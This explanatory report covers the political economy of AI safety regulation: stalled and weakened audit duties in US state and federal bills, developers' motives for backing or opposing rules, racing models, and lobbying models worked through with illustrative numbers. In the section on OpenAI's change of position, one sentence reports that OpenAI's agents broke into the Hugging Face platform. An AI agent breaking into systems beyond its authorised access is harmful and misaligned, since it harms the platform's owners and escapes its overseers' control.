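# Political constraints on the adoption of AI safety regulation, and how to model them

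## What has to happen before a proposed AI safety rule changes what developers do?

AI safety regulation is the set of rules governments use to try to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, such as large cyberattacks or the loss of human control. Most of these rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A typical rule requires a developer to publish a safety plan, report dangerous incidents or let outsiders check its work.

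Legislators, governors, judges and company executives all influence whether a proposed AI safety rule comes into force, in what form, and with what result. Many of them have reasons to prefer a weaker rule or none. These political questions are separate from the largely technical question of whether the rule would reduce risk if it were in force.

### The steps between a proposal and its effect

Someone has to propose the rule, and a government then has to adopt it by enacting it. A voluntary rule counts as adopted when a company formally accepts it. The adopted version is often weaker than the draft. An agency or a prosecutor then has to enforce the rule, and developers have to comply with it.

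Independent safety audits, in which an outside body checks whether a developer follows its own safety plan and the law, have run into trouble at several of these points. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have subjected developers' safeguards to third-party audits, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said at a hearing transcribed by CalMatters that Newsom's veto message set up a working group, whose report then fed into a new bill, SB 53. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added audits to SB 53 without a dissenting vote and over technology companies' objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee delayed the start of the audits until 2030 to give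 an auditing industry time to grow.

That summer, amendments removed the audits from the bill. The committee's next analysis lists this first among the changes that narrowed the bill to "address opposition concerns". The same amendments raised the revenue above which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. SB 53 became law that September. The final version of New York's RAISE Act also dropped an annual audit that the original had required, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

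Illinois did adopt the duty, in a law its governor signed on July 6, 2026. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The state attorney general can seek penalties, with a maximum of $1 million the first time a developer breaks the law and $3 million after that, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The audits start in January 2028, so there is no evidence yet on how strictly Illinois will enforce the duty or how well developers will comply. California returned to the subject in September 2026 with two laws that regulate auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires developers to undergo an audit.

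In Congress, the idea has not got past the second step. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would have independent verification organisations review frontier developers, but in September it was still waiting for a committee hearing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In December, a state legislator and a privacy advocate told a Washington panel that they did not expect Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

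Passing a law also leaves many decisions unmade. A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) listed choices that California still had to make well: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety plans must be, and how officials should sort incoming reports of AI incidents. Adopted rules can also be reversed. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early-warning system modelled on financial regulation, cites the US executive order on AI, EO 14110, which was revoked and replaced by a deregulatory one.

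Even if developers comply fully, a rule may achieve less than its drafters hoped. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A developer could pass every audit the law requires and still release a dangerous model if the auditors have no test for that danger.

### The actors and what they want

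Developers want freedom to release products, low compliance costs and predictable rules, but they do not all take the same position on regulation. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, and in September 2026 it supported a federal audit mandate for the first time, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, although it backed only parts of the bill. Trade associations speak for the wider industry. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the December panel that the aim was a "harmonized national approach" and that lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure.

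Some investors spend heavily on elections to protect their returns on the companies they have funded. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and an OpenAI cofounder gave the first $100 million to Leading the Future, according to Semafor's *Debatable*. It is a super PAC, a US committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The head of an affiliated group argued that start-ups could not navigate some 1,200 state proposals and laws.

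Legislators want to win re-election, get credit for laws, and protect their committees' jurisdictions. Obernolte and Trahan split their original 269-page draft into eleven bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI after the November 2026 elections to protect their own jurisdictions. Neither episode had much to do with the merits of any safety rule.

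Presidents and governors can sign, veto or undermine a law, and they weigh safety against economic growth and their own authority. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules would hurt the United States in its competition with China. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governors of Florida and California, a Republican and a Democrat, both objected. Regulators need a clear mandate, expert staff and information held mostly by the companies. Judges act only when somebody sues, and they are supposed to decide whether a rule is lawful, regardless of whether they think it is wise. An opponent who has lost in the legislature can therefore try again in court.

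Voters want protection from harm, but also jobs and cheap electricity, and few follow the details of a bill. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of the respondents to an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined AI with data centers, so the poll is weak evidence of demand for safety rules in particular. Campaign groups try to turn such general concern into legal text. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors with the accounting firms that check company finances, and mentions that the group's experts offered input on the wording of the Illinois bill.

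### Why the public is harder to organise than the industry

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a large stake often defeats a large group with a small one. People share in a public benefit whether or not they helped win it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. That reason is stronger in larger groups, where each contribution matters less.

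Some invented figures illustrate the effect. Suppose an audit duty costs five developers $40 million a year each and is worth $5 a year to each of 100 million households. Society gains $300 million a year, because households gain $500 million and developers lose $200 million. But each developer has reason to spend up to $40 million a year on stopping the rule, and with only five firms involved, each can see whether the others are contributing to the effort. A household has only $5 a year at stake, which is less than the value of an hour spent writing to a legislator, and one letter will almost certainly not decide the matter.

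George Stigler argued in 1971 that firms with concentrated stakes have stronger incentives to influence rulemaking than dispersed consumers do, so regulation often ends up serving the firms, a problem known as regulatory capture (summarised in Carvão, Adler and colleagues, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, 2026). Besides money, firms have close relationships with decision-makers, technical knowledge, and lawyers who can shape draft language and later litigate over its meaning, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026).

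Olson's argument describes a tendency, and there are clear recent exceptions. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In May 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after CCIA had asked him to veto it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts both among the industry's setbacks. The Illinois House passed its audit law unanimously, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, but OpenAI supported the law, so the vote is a poor test of whether the public can win against united industry opposition. Campaign groups also reduce the problem Olson describes, because a few donors and employees do work that millions of households would not do separately.

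### Frictionless compliance

Many proposals for AI governance assume frictionless compliance, meaning that a proposed rule is enacted as drafted, enforced and obeyed at no political cost. Authors rarely state this assumption. It usually enters through a conditional clause, when an argument moves from what a rule would do if it were in force to what governments should do now.

The influential white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes safety standards for frontier models, reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to secure compliance, possibly including a licence to deploy or even develop a model. It describes the standards as ones that, "if adopted, would provide some guardrails". It later lists six assumptions that deserve more scrutiny, but they don't include whether a legislature would pass the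 rules or what it would remove before passing them. The six concern how to define frontier AI, how dangerous it will become and how soon, whether training will stay expensive, how well anyone can anticipate the risks, whether companies would move abroad to escape the rules, and whether society could defend itself against dangerous capabilities.

Anderljung and colleagues assume that rules will be enacted, but they treat enforcement and compliance as problems to solve. They write that standards help only insofar as developers comply with them, and they discuss fines, inspections and the revocation of licences at some length. They also warn of regulatory capture and of agencies without enough expertise.

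A paper about design can reasonably leave out the politics, since it is hard to compare two rules while the politics of both keep changing. But a reader who takes the benefit of a rule in force for the benefit to expect from proposing it can rank proposals in the wrong order. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a system for automated policy analysis, multiplies each measure's chance of adoption by its effectiveness once implemented. In its results, a licence for frontier models is effective but unadoptable, voluntary commitments are adopted but ineffective, and bans on deepfakes and scams do well on both counts. The paper offers its forward-looking results as stress tests rather than predictions, so the result for licences is a model's estimate and could change with events.

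### A running example: the audit duty

A rule might require frontier developers to undergo independent safety audits. Its strictness, *s*, runs from 0 (no rule) to 1 (the rule that would be best if politics did not matter). Strictness would depend on factors such as how often audits take place, how much auditors may see and how large the penalties are. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 was stricter than the Illinois law on at least two of these points. It required an audit every six months, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts its maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. Nobody has measured *s* for either text.

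Let the net social benefit of the duty, with industry's costs included, be

W(s) = 10s − 5s²

The numbers are illustrative and the units arbitrary. One can read 10s as the benefit from lower risk, which grows in proportion to strictness, and 5s² as the cost, which grows slowly at first and then faster. The slope of the curve, 10 − 10s, reaches zero at s = 1, where W peaks at 5.

A rule at half strictness yields W(0.5) = 3.75, three quarters of the maximum. The loss from a weaker rule is 5(1 − s)², so the first concessions reduce the benefit to society only slightly, and later ones reduce it by increasing amounts. This pattern follows from the chosen curve and may not hold for real audits. If auditors learn nothing useful without examining the model itself, removing that one power could eliminate most of the benefit.

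W(s) describes a rule that is already in force and obeyed, so estimating a proposal's expected effect requires following it through the steps that come before that. Suppose the draft has s = 1 and that, at full effect, audits would cut the risk of a severe accident by 50%.

| Step | Value, given the steps before it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| A government adopts the duty in some form | 0.4 | 0.4 |
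| Share of the draft's force that survives in the adopted version | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Compliance with the adopted version, under the enforcement it receives | 0.7 | 0.168 |
| Reduction in risk at full effect | 0.5 | 0.084 |

The expected reduction is 8.4%, about a sixth of the 50% that frictionless compliance would achieve. The duty has a 0.4 probability of passing, in which case risk falls by 21%; otherwise risk does not fall at all. Better auditing methods alone cannot close the gap, because even if an audit removed the risk altogether, the expected reduction would be only 16.8%. Raising the probability of adoption from 0.4 to 0.5 would increase the expected reduction from 8.4% to 10.5%, slightly more than adding 0.1 to any one of the other three values would.

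It is unclear whether 0.4 is a plausible chance of adoption. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12%, but that count includes AI bills of every kind. Of the four state bills described above that at some stage contained an audit duty for developers, one became law with the duty intact. Four prominent cases are far too few to estimate a probability, but they show that a bill's chance of passing can be very different from its chance of passing with its audit duty intact.

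Each value in the table must be conditional on the steps before it. The 0.7 is the rate of compliance with the weakened duty once a government has adopted it. If an expert instead estimated a 0.28 chance that a given developer will ever comply with such a duty, that figure would already include the 0.4 chance of adoption (0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28), and multiplying by 0.4 again would count the same obstacle twice. An analyst also can't take the 0.7 from compliance with a milder law, because developers might readily publish a safety plan, as SB 53 requires, and still resist an auditor who asks to see their internal records. A stricter draft could lower both the chance of adoption and the rate of compliance, so simple multiplication needs its own justification.

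## Why do some AI developers oppose safety rules while others ask for them?

A safety rule can change a developer's profit through its own costs, its rivals' costs and the pace of the race between them. In symbols,

Δπ = −C + R + P

where C is what the developer pays to comply, R is the profit it gains from customers that its rivals lose, and P is what a slower or safer race is worth to it. A developer that cares only about profit supports the rule if Δπ is positive. R is negative if the rule spares a competitor, and P can be negative for a company that needs speed to catch up with the leader.

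A rule's net cost to a developer also depends on what would happen without it. A developer that expects states to impose audits costing $50 million a year would save $30 million a year by backing a federal requirement that replaces them and costs $20 million. The R Street Institute, a US think tank critical of AI regulation, counts fear of harsher laws among the reasons AI companies try to shape the rules.

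### Raising rivals' costs

Suppose an audit requirement costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a firm with $10 billion a year and 40% for a firm with $50 million. The smaller firm might have to close or sell itself, and the larger one could gain its customers. A firm can therefore profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors enough. Economists call the strategy of seeking such rules "raising rivals' costs".

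The large firm still has to recover its own $20 million. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, it needs $100 million of new revenue to break even. It would get that if four start-ups with $50 million each in revenue closed and half of their business came to it. With only a quarter of their business, it would lose $10 million a year on the rule.

*Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) builds this mechanism into a model of an industry whose firms differ in productivity. In the model, large firms lobby for stricter rules when the rules raise fixed costs, which are the same for every firm. No firm lobbies for rules that raise only the cost of each unit sold. Macedoni and Weinberger also classified more than 30,000 US lobbying reports as supporting or opposing stricter regulation, using a ChatGPT tool they had trained on about 3,000 reports they read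 themselves. Firms with higher revenue were more likely to support stricter rules, especially in concentrated industries.

The study covers many industries, and its lessons for AI are mixed. Firms with a lot of physical capital or debt tended to oppose regulation, probably because they find it harder to adapt. Frontier developers are large firms in a concentrated industry, but they also depend on very expensive data centers.

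### Do incumbents want rules to shut out entrants?

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accused Anthropic and OpenAI in a September 2026 post of making a "bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post. Another column on the same conservative site, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), makes the fixed-cost argument that a large company can easily absorb the cost of an audit but a start-up can't.

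The argument applies poorly to laws that exempt small firms. California's SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the Illinois audit law has the same threshold. If a duty costs $20 million and has that exemption, the $50 million start-up pays nothing and stays in business. The $10 billion firm pays $20 million and gains no customers, so R is zero or slightly negative. A firm just above the threshold pays about 4% of its revenue. That might discourage some firms from growing past $500 million, but it is a much smaller obstacle than the 40% the start-up would pay without the exemption.

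The charge is more plausible when the threshold depends on the model instead of the company's revenue. OpenAI wants national rules based on what models can do, not on company size, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. OpenAI says the rules should cover only the handful of companies building the most powerful models and should not restrict open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Such a rule would exempt most start-ups, but it would cover one that trained a model as powerful as OpenAI's, however little it earned.

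Fixed costs also matter little in competition between the largest developers. Meta, which the Townhall column names as the rival most exposed to regulation, made more than $60 billion in profit in the previous year and could easily afford a $20 million audit. It is exposed because its models are open. A developer can't withdraw a model that the public has already downloaded, so a duty to control how people use a model could cost OpenAI little but be impossible for Meta to meet. Whether a law shuts out rivals therefore depends on what it requires as well as whom it exempts.

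### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described how two groups with different motives can support the same regulation. His example was US laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers profited from them because legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law.

The R Street Institute applies the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and says that such alliances need not be cynical. But it argues that the resulting rules burden small firms most, and that the leading developers have a motive to want this because competition has cut quality-adjusted prices for generative AI by about 80% since 2023. The institute prefers private governance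 through insurers and standard-setting bodies.

A company's public statements can't show whether it supports a safety rule out of concern about the danger or to shut out competitors, since it would say the same things in either case. The terms it supports and its own conduct are better evidence. A company that wants to shut out competitors is likely to resist exemptions for small firms, favor duties it already meets, and try to influence who does the auditing. A company that is worried about the danger is likely to accept duties that hurt it as much as its rivals, still support the bill when it might pass, and take some costly precautions without waiting for a law.

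Anthropic has supported measures that could hurt it commercially and one that might give it an advantage. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for legislation that would let the government block the training and internal use of a model as well as its release (summarised in a hostile commentary, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026). He also said that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Such restrictions and delays would be expensive for a leading developer. But Amodei also named METR, an evaluation group, as a suitable outside inspector, and Sacks claims that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If he is right, the inspections might be easier for Anthropic than for its competitors.

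A company can have both motives at once, and the benefit W(s) of a rule in force is the same whoever asked for it. Motives matter more for predicting what the company will do next. A company that wanted the rule as a barrier to entry will lose interest if legislators exempt small firms.

### Why firms in a race may want a common limit

Sacks replied to the developers who asked for regulation that they should slow down if their unreleased models are so dangerous, and that they need nobody's permission to do so. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows why a profit-seeking firm might refuse to slow down alone and still welcome a rule that slows everyone.

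The firms in the model are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but slows the firm down. A catastrophe harms every firm, including those that lost the race or never entered it.

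Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes the race more dangerous, because each firm shifts a larger share of its resources towards speed. Above a critical market size, the firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, but they race anyway. Dropping out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe that its rivals caused, and it would give up any chance of the prize.

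An invented example, much simpler than the paper's model, shows how this can happen. The winner earns 100 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 100 if there is one. A firm's expected payoff is 100 × (chance of no catastrophe) × (chance of winning) − 100 × (chance of catastrophe).

| Situation | Firm's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe | Firm's expected payoff |
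|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms race | 50% | 10% | 35 |
| Five firms race | 20% | 20% | −4 |
| One of the five drops out and four race | 0% | 18% | −18 |
| One of the five slows down alone | 10% | 19% | −10.9 |
| A common rule slows all five | 20% | 5% | 14 |

With five firms, each gets a payoff of −4 from racing and would get 0 if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out gets −18 and one that slows down alone gets −10.9, so each keeps racing. A common rule raises every firm's payoff to 14 without changing anyone's chance of winning. In the notation above, P is 18, so each firm would accept a compliance cost of up to 18. The example ignores what firms lose by waiting longer for the prize.

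Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026), his university's policy school, that calls for industry-wide rules need not come only from public spirit. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. When there are few competitors, more resources can make the race safer.

Economists disagree about how much one firm's restraint can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors find that if one company can credibly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that rivals slow down only partially, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In his main scenario, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of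 catastrophe. Under a common rule, that period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Several of the inputs, including the 75%, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the results illustrate a mechanism and don't forecast the risk.

Anthropic made a similar argument about its own conduct in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone would help nobody if rivals carried on.

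Competition can lead AI firms to delay a release as well as to rush it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that must decide whether to release a possibly unsafe system now or test it first. A large first-mover advantage can lead both to release too early. But if testing reveals little and the two systems are likely to share the same flaws, each firm may prefer to wait and learn from its rival's release. A firm in that position has less need for a rule that restrains its rival.

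A firm that wants a common limit also has to know whether its rivals are respecting it. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a delay in seeing that a competitor has stopped leads to further development and a higher risk of disaster. A self-interested developer therefore has a reason to want outside inspectors in its competitors' offices, and to accept them in its own in exchange.

The two explanations of industry support predict that companies will ask for different rules. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs should want expensive requirements that apply to small firms. If it is trying to escape a race, it should want limits on speed that bind every serious competitor, and it has little reason to care about firms far from the frontier. Amodei's proposals fit the race explanation better, because they include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems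 help to build their successors.

The five firms in the table are identical, but real firms differ. A leading company may support a speed limit partly because it preserves its lead, and a company in fourth place may oppose the limit for the same reason.

### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

Developers also care about where in the supply chain a rule applies. A general-purpose producer such as OpenAI makes a model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model the two as a sequence of moves:

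1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the producer, the specialist or both.
2. The producer and the specialist agree how to share the revenue.
3. The producer chooses how much to invest in safety.
4. The specialist adds further safety, or walks away, in which case neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, since customers pay more for a safer product. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies share revenue equally, and the producer brings safety to *a* and the specialist raises it to *b*, the producer earns b/2 − a² and the specialist earns b/2 − (b − a)².

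Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the producer, to reach 0.49. The producer can invest nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The producer's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's falls to 0.0049, still slightly better than walking away. The product ends up at 0.49, less safe than without the rule.

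With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist reduces safety. Below 0.375, the producer earns more by investing as before, so the rule has no effect. Above 0.5, the minimum is higher than the level of safety the companies would have provided without it, so it can't reduce safety as long as they still make the product. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, for every division of revenue that leaves both companies a share, there is some weak rule on the specialist that reduces safety.

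A stronger rule for both companies can leave everyone better off. If the producer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must raise that to 1, each adds 0.5 and earns 0.25. Safety doubles and both profits rise by a third. The companies could not rely on a private promise to do this, because once the producer had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25 unless a rule required the full 0.5.

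The rule can be too strict to be useful. If the specialist's minimum is always twice the producer's, both companies gain as long as the producer's minimum is between 0.25 and 0.75. When the producer's minimum reaches 1, they earn nothing, and above 1 neither would take part.

In the model, a weak rule backfires only if customers reward safety. Otherwise the producer would invest nothing even without the rule, so a weak rule would have no investment to displace. The model also assumes full compliance and leaves out harm to people other than the customers. It still shows why general-purpose producers would prefer rules that apply only to the businesses using their models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for duties on frontier developers, which is closer to the case where regulation makes a shared commitment binding.

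### What the companies have said and done

Andreessen Horowitz has consistently opposed AI safety rules. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Marc Andreessen has also claimed that Biden administration officials told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies", according to PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026), a partisan column that does not give the officials' side. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a critical account from a campaign group, reports that the firm successfully pushed for the executive order against state AI laws.

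Fixed costs explain why an investor in start-ups would oppose rules that apply to start-ups. They explain less well why it would oppose laws that apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. The firm may expect some of its companies to reach that threshold, or legislators to lower it later.

Google and Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Gan notes that this voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits carries no penalties and does not limit the speed of development, so signing it is weak evidence that a company would accept a binding law. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was among the executives who backed stronger guardrails or a slower pace that month, according to Goble's personal newsletter (*AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, 2026).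 His general support does not commit Google to any bill.

Anthropic has supported tighter regulation for longer than OpenAI, but not all of its investors agree. Joe Lonsdale, a cofounder of the software company Palantir, warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI wanted could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). His warning is more credible because he would profit from an oligopoly as an Anthropic shareholder, although he also invests in other technology companies.

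OpenAI has changed its position the most. In March 2025, *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (Axios, 2025) described how leading AI companies had moved from asking for regulation to talking about growth and competition with China. By April 2026, OpenAI was suggesting audits and incident reporting. At the same time, Fortune (2026) reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC whose biggest donor was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was opposing the congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI's policy agenda now lists that act among the state laws it supports. Brockman's donations were his own, so they are weaker evidence of the company's position than its lobbying would be.

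On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) asked Congress for regulation based on models' capabilities and promised that OpenAI would keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the requests included common testing standards, independent assessments, incident reports, and evaluations that a model would have to undergo before release. These evaluations could delay OpenAI's own products.

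The race alone can't explain why OpenAI changed its position when it did, since it was already racing when it resisted such rules. The company pointed to a recent jump in capabilities. Its agents had also broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that July, which may have made both a catastrophe and a harsher law seem more likely. Sacks gave a less flattering reason, that developers face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack.

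OpenAI endorsed four California bills on the same day, including some it had previously lobbied against, according to NDTV. The legislature had already passed all four, so the endorsement came too late to help them pass. Governor Newsom signed two of them that day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

Most of the new duties also fell on other organisations. The two laws Newsom signed regulate auditors, and AB 1864 requires gene-synthesis companies to screen for dangerous sequences, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). Only SB 1119, which requires child-safety audits of companion chatbots, placed its main duties on companies that run AI products. The rules OpenAI asked Congress for would have burdened it more, but OpenAI did not name a federal bill.

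## How does lobbying change the content of AI safety rules?

Lobbying is any attempt to influence a decision-maker through money, information or help with drafting. A firm can offer officials something they want, such as campaign funds, in exchange for weakening a rule. It can also give them information that changes what they believe, for example about how much an audit would cost. The exchange usually makes the rule worse for the public, but information can make it better if it is true.

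### Paying for a weaker rule

The standard model of how interest groups exchange contributions for policy comes from *Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman 1992, final version 1994). Grossman and Helpman wrote it to explain why some industries get more protection from imports than others. *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (Grossman and Helpman 2000) later described the policymaker as a seller and the interest groups as buyers. The policymaker cares about the general welfare, but also wants contributions that could finance a re-election campaign.

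Applied to the audit duty, the model runs as follows:

1. The industry's lobby announces a payment schedule C(s), which sets out how much it will contribute at each level of strictness.
2. The government chooses the strictness that maximises C(s) + aW(s), where *a* is the weight it puts on public welfare relative to contributions.
3. The lobby pays the amount it promised for that level.

The lobby must leave the government at least as well off as it would be if the government refused the money and adopted the best rule. The lobby keeps any gain beyond that, so it does best by steering the government to the strictness that maximises the lobby's own payoff plus *a* times W.

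Suppose the duty costs the industry 4s. With W(s) = 10s − 5s², as before, the outcome maximises

−4s + a(10s − 5s²)

The slope is zero where 10a(1 − s) = 4, which gives

s = 1 − 0.4/a

If *a* is below 0.4, the formula gives a negative number and the government adopts no rule. The government counts the industry's costs twice, once in the public's welfare, W, and again through the contributions. The industry's loss can be larger than the cost to society, because some of the profit firms lose goes to their customers or to other companies.

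| Weight on welfare (a) | Strictness (s) | Loss the industry avoids | What the lobby pays | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

At a = 1, the lobby pays 0.8 to lower strictness from 1 to 0.6, which saves the industry 1.6. It stops there because further concessions would cost it more than they are worth. Lowering strictness from 1 to 0.9 saves the industry 0.4, and society loses only 0.05. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 saves the industry another 0.4, but society loses 0.45, and the lobby would have to compensate the government for all of that loss.

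A rival lobby changes both the rule and how much the industry pays to influence it. Suppose a safety group's members gain 2s from the duty and the group can also make contributions. At a = 1, strictness rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The industry now pays 0.6 to avoid a loss of 0.8, a much worse bargain than before, because it has to outbid the safety group's offer for a stricter rule. The safety group pays 0.2. If its members gained 4s, their stake would match the industry's and the government would adopt the best rule. Such a group rarely raises that much, even when its members' combined stake is large, for the reasons Olson gave.

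The industry may also be divided. Macedoni and Weinberger use a version of the same model in which the government favors the profits of either large or small firms. If it favors large firms and the rule mainly raises fixed costs, lobbying can produce a stricter rule than a government concerned only with consumers would choose.

The weight *a* depends partly on voters. When Grossman and Helpman added an election to the model, parties put more weight on welfare if more voters understood the policies on offer, and if advertising did less to sway the rest.

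### Small payments and large effects

Companies often spend very little on politics compared with what a rule could cost them, but small payments can still affect the rule. In the model, the payment covers what the government gives up, which can be far less than what the industry gains. At a = 0.1, the lobby can block the audit duty altogether by paying 0.5, one eighth of the 4 it would otherwise lose. A small payment may therefore mean either that officials resist influence or that they sell it cheaply.

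A threat can cost the industry even less. Grossman and Helpman note that a lobby could promise money to the policymaker's opponent as well as to the policymaker. Suppose that, at a = 1, the industry can credibly threaten to damage the government's re-election chances by 0.8 if the government adopts the full rule. The government would then accept s = 0.6 without receiving a contribution. The industry would avoid the same loss of 1.6, and there would be no contribution on record.

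There is also evidence that officials care a great deal about welfare. Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in *Protection for Sale*, compared the model's predictions with US trade protection in 1983 and found them consistent. They estimated that the government gave welfare 50 to 88 times as much weight as contributions. With a = 50, the formula above gives s = 0.992, so contributions would hardly affect the audit duty.

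Applying that estimate to AI would be risky because it comes from one country's trade policy more than forty years ago, and economists have questioned the test behind it. *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2006) simulated a simpler world in which organised industries get protection when imports surge. The standard test still produced estimates that fit Grossman and Helpman's model. *Protection for Sale* (Song, 2008) objects that the model gives lobby groups full power to set the agenda. In a legislature, committee chairs and governors also decide which options get a vote.

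If the high estimate is roughly right for AI too, campaign money alone can't explain large changes to a bill. Information, or a threat that officials take seriously, would have to explain most of the change.

### Supplying information that officials lack

AI developers know more than legislators about how their models work and what a safety test would cost. An official can benefit from this knowledge but has to take into account the developer's interest in the outcome, as Grossman and Helpman point out.

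Suppose officials don't know whether the social cost of the audit duty is 5s² or 10s², and think both equally likely. The best strictness is 1 if the cost is low and 0.5 if it is high. Without further information, officials would choose about 0.67. The developers know which cost is correct, but they lose 4s in either case, so they always want a weaker rule. They would claim that the cost is high even if it were low, so officials would learn nothing from the claim.

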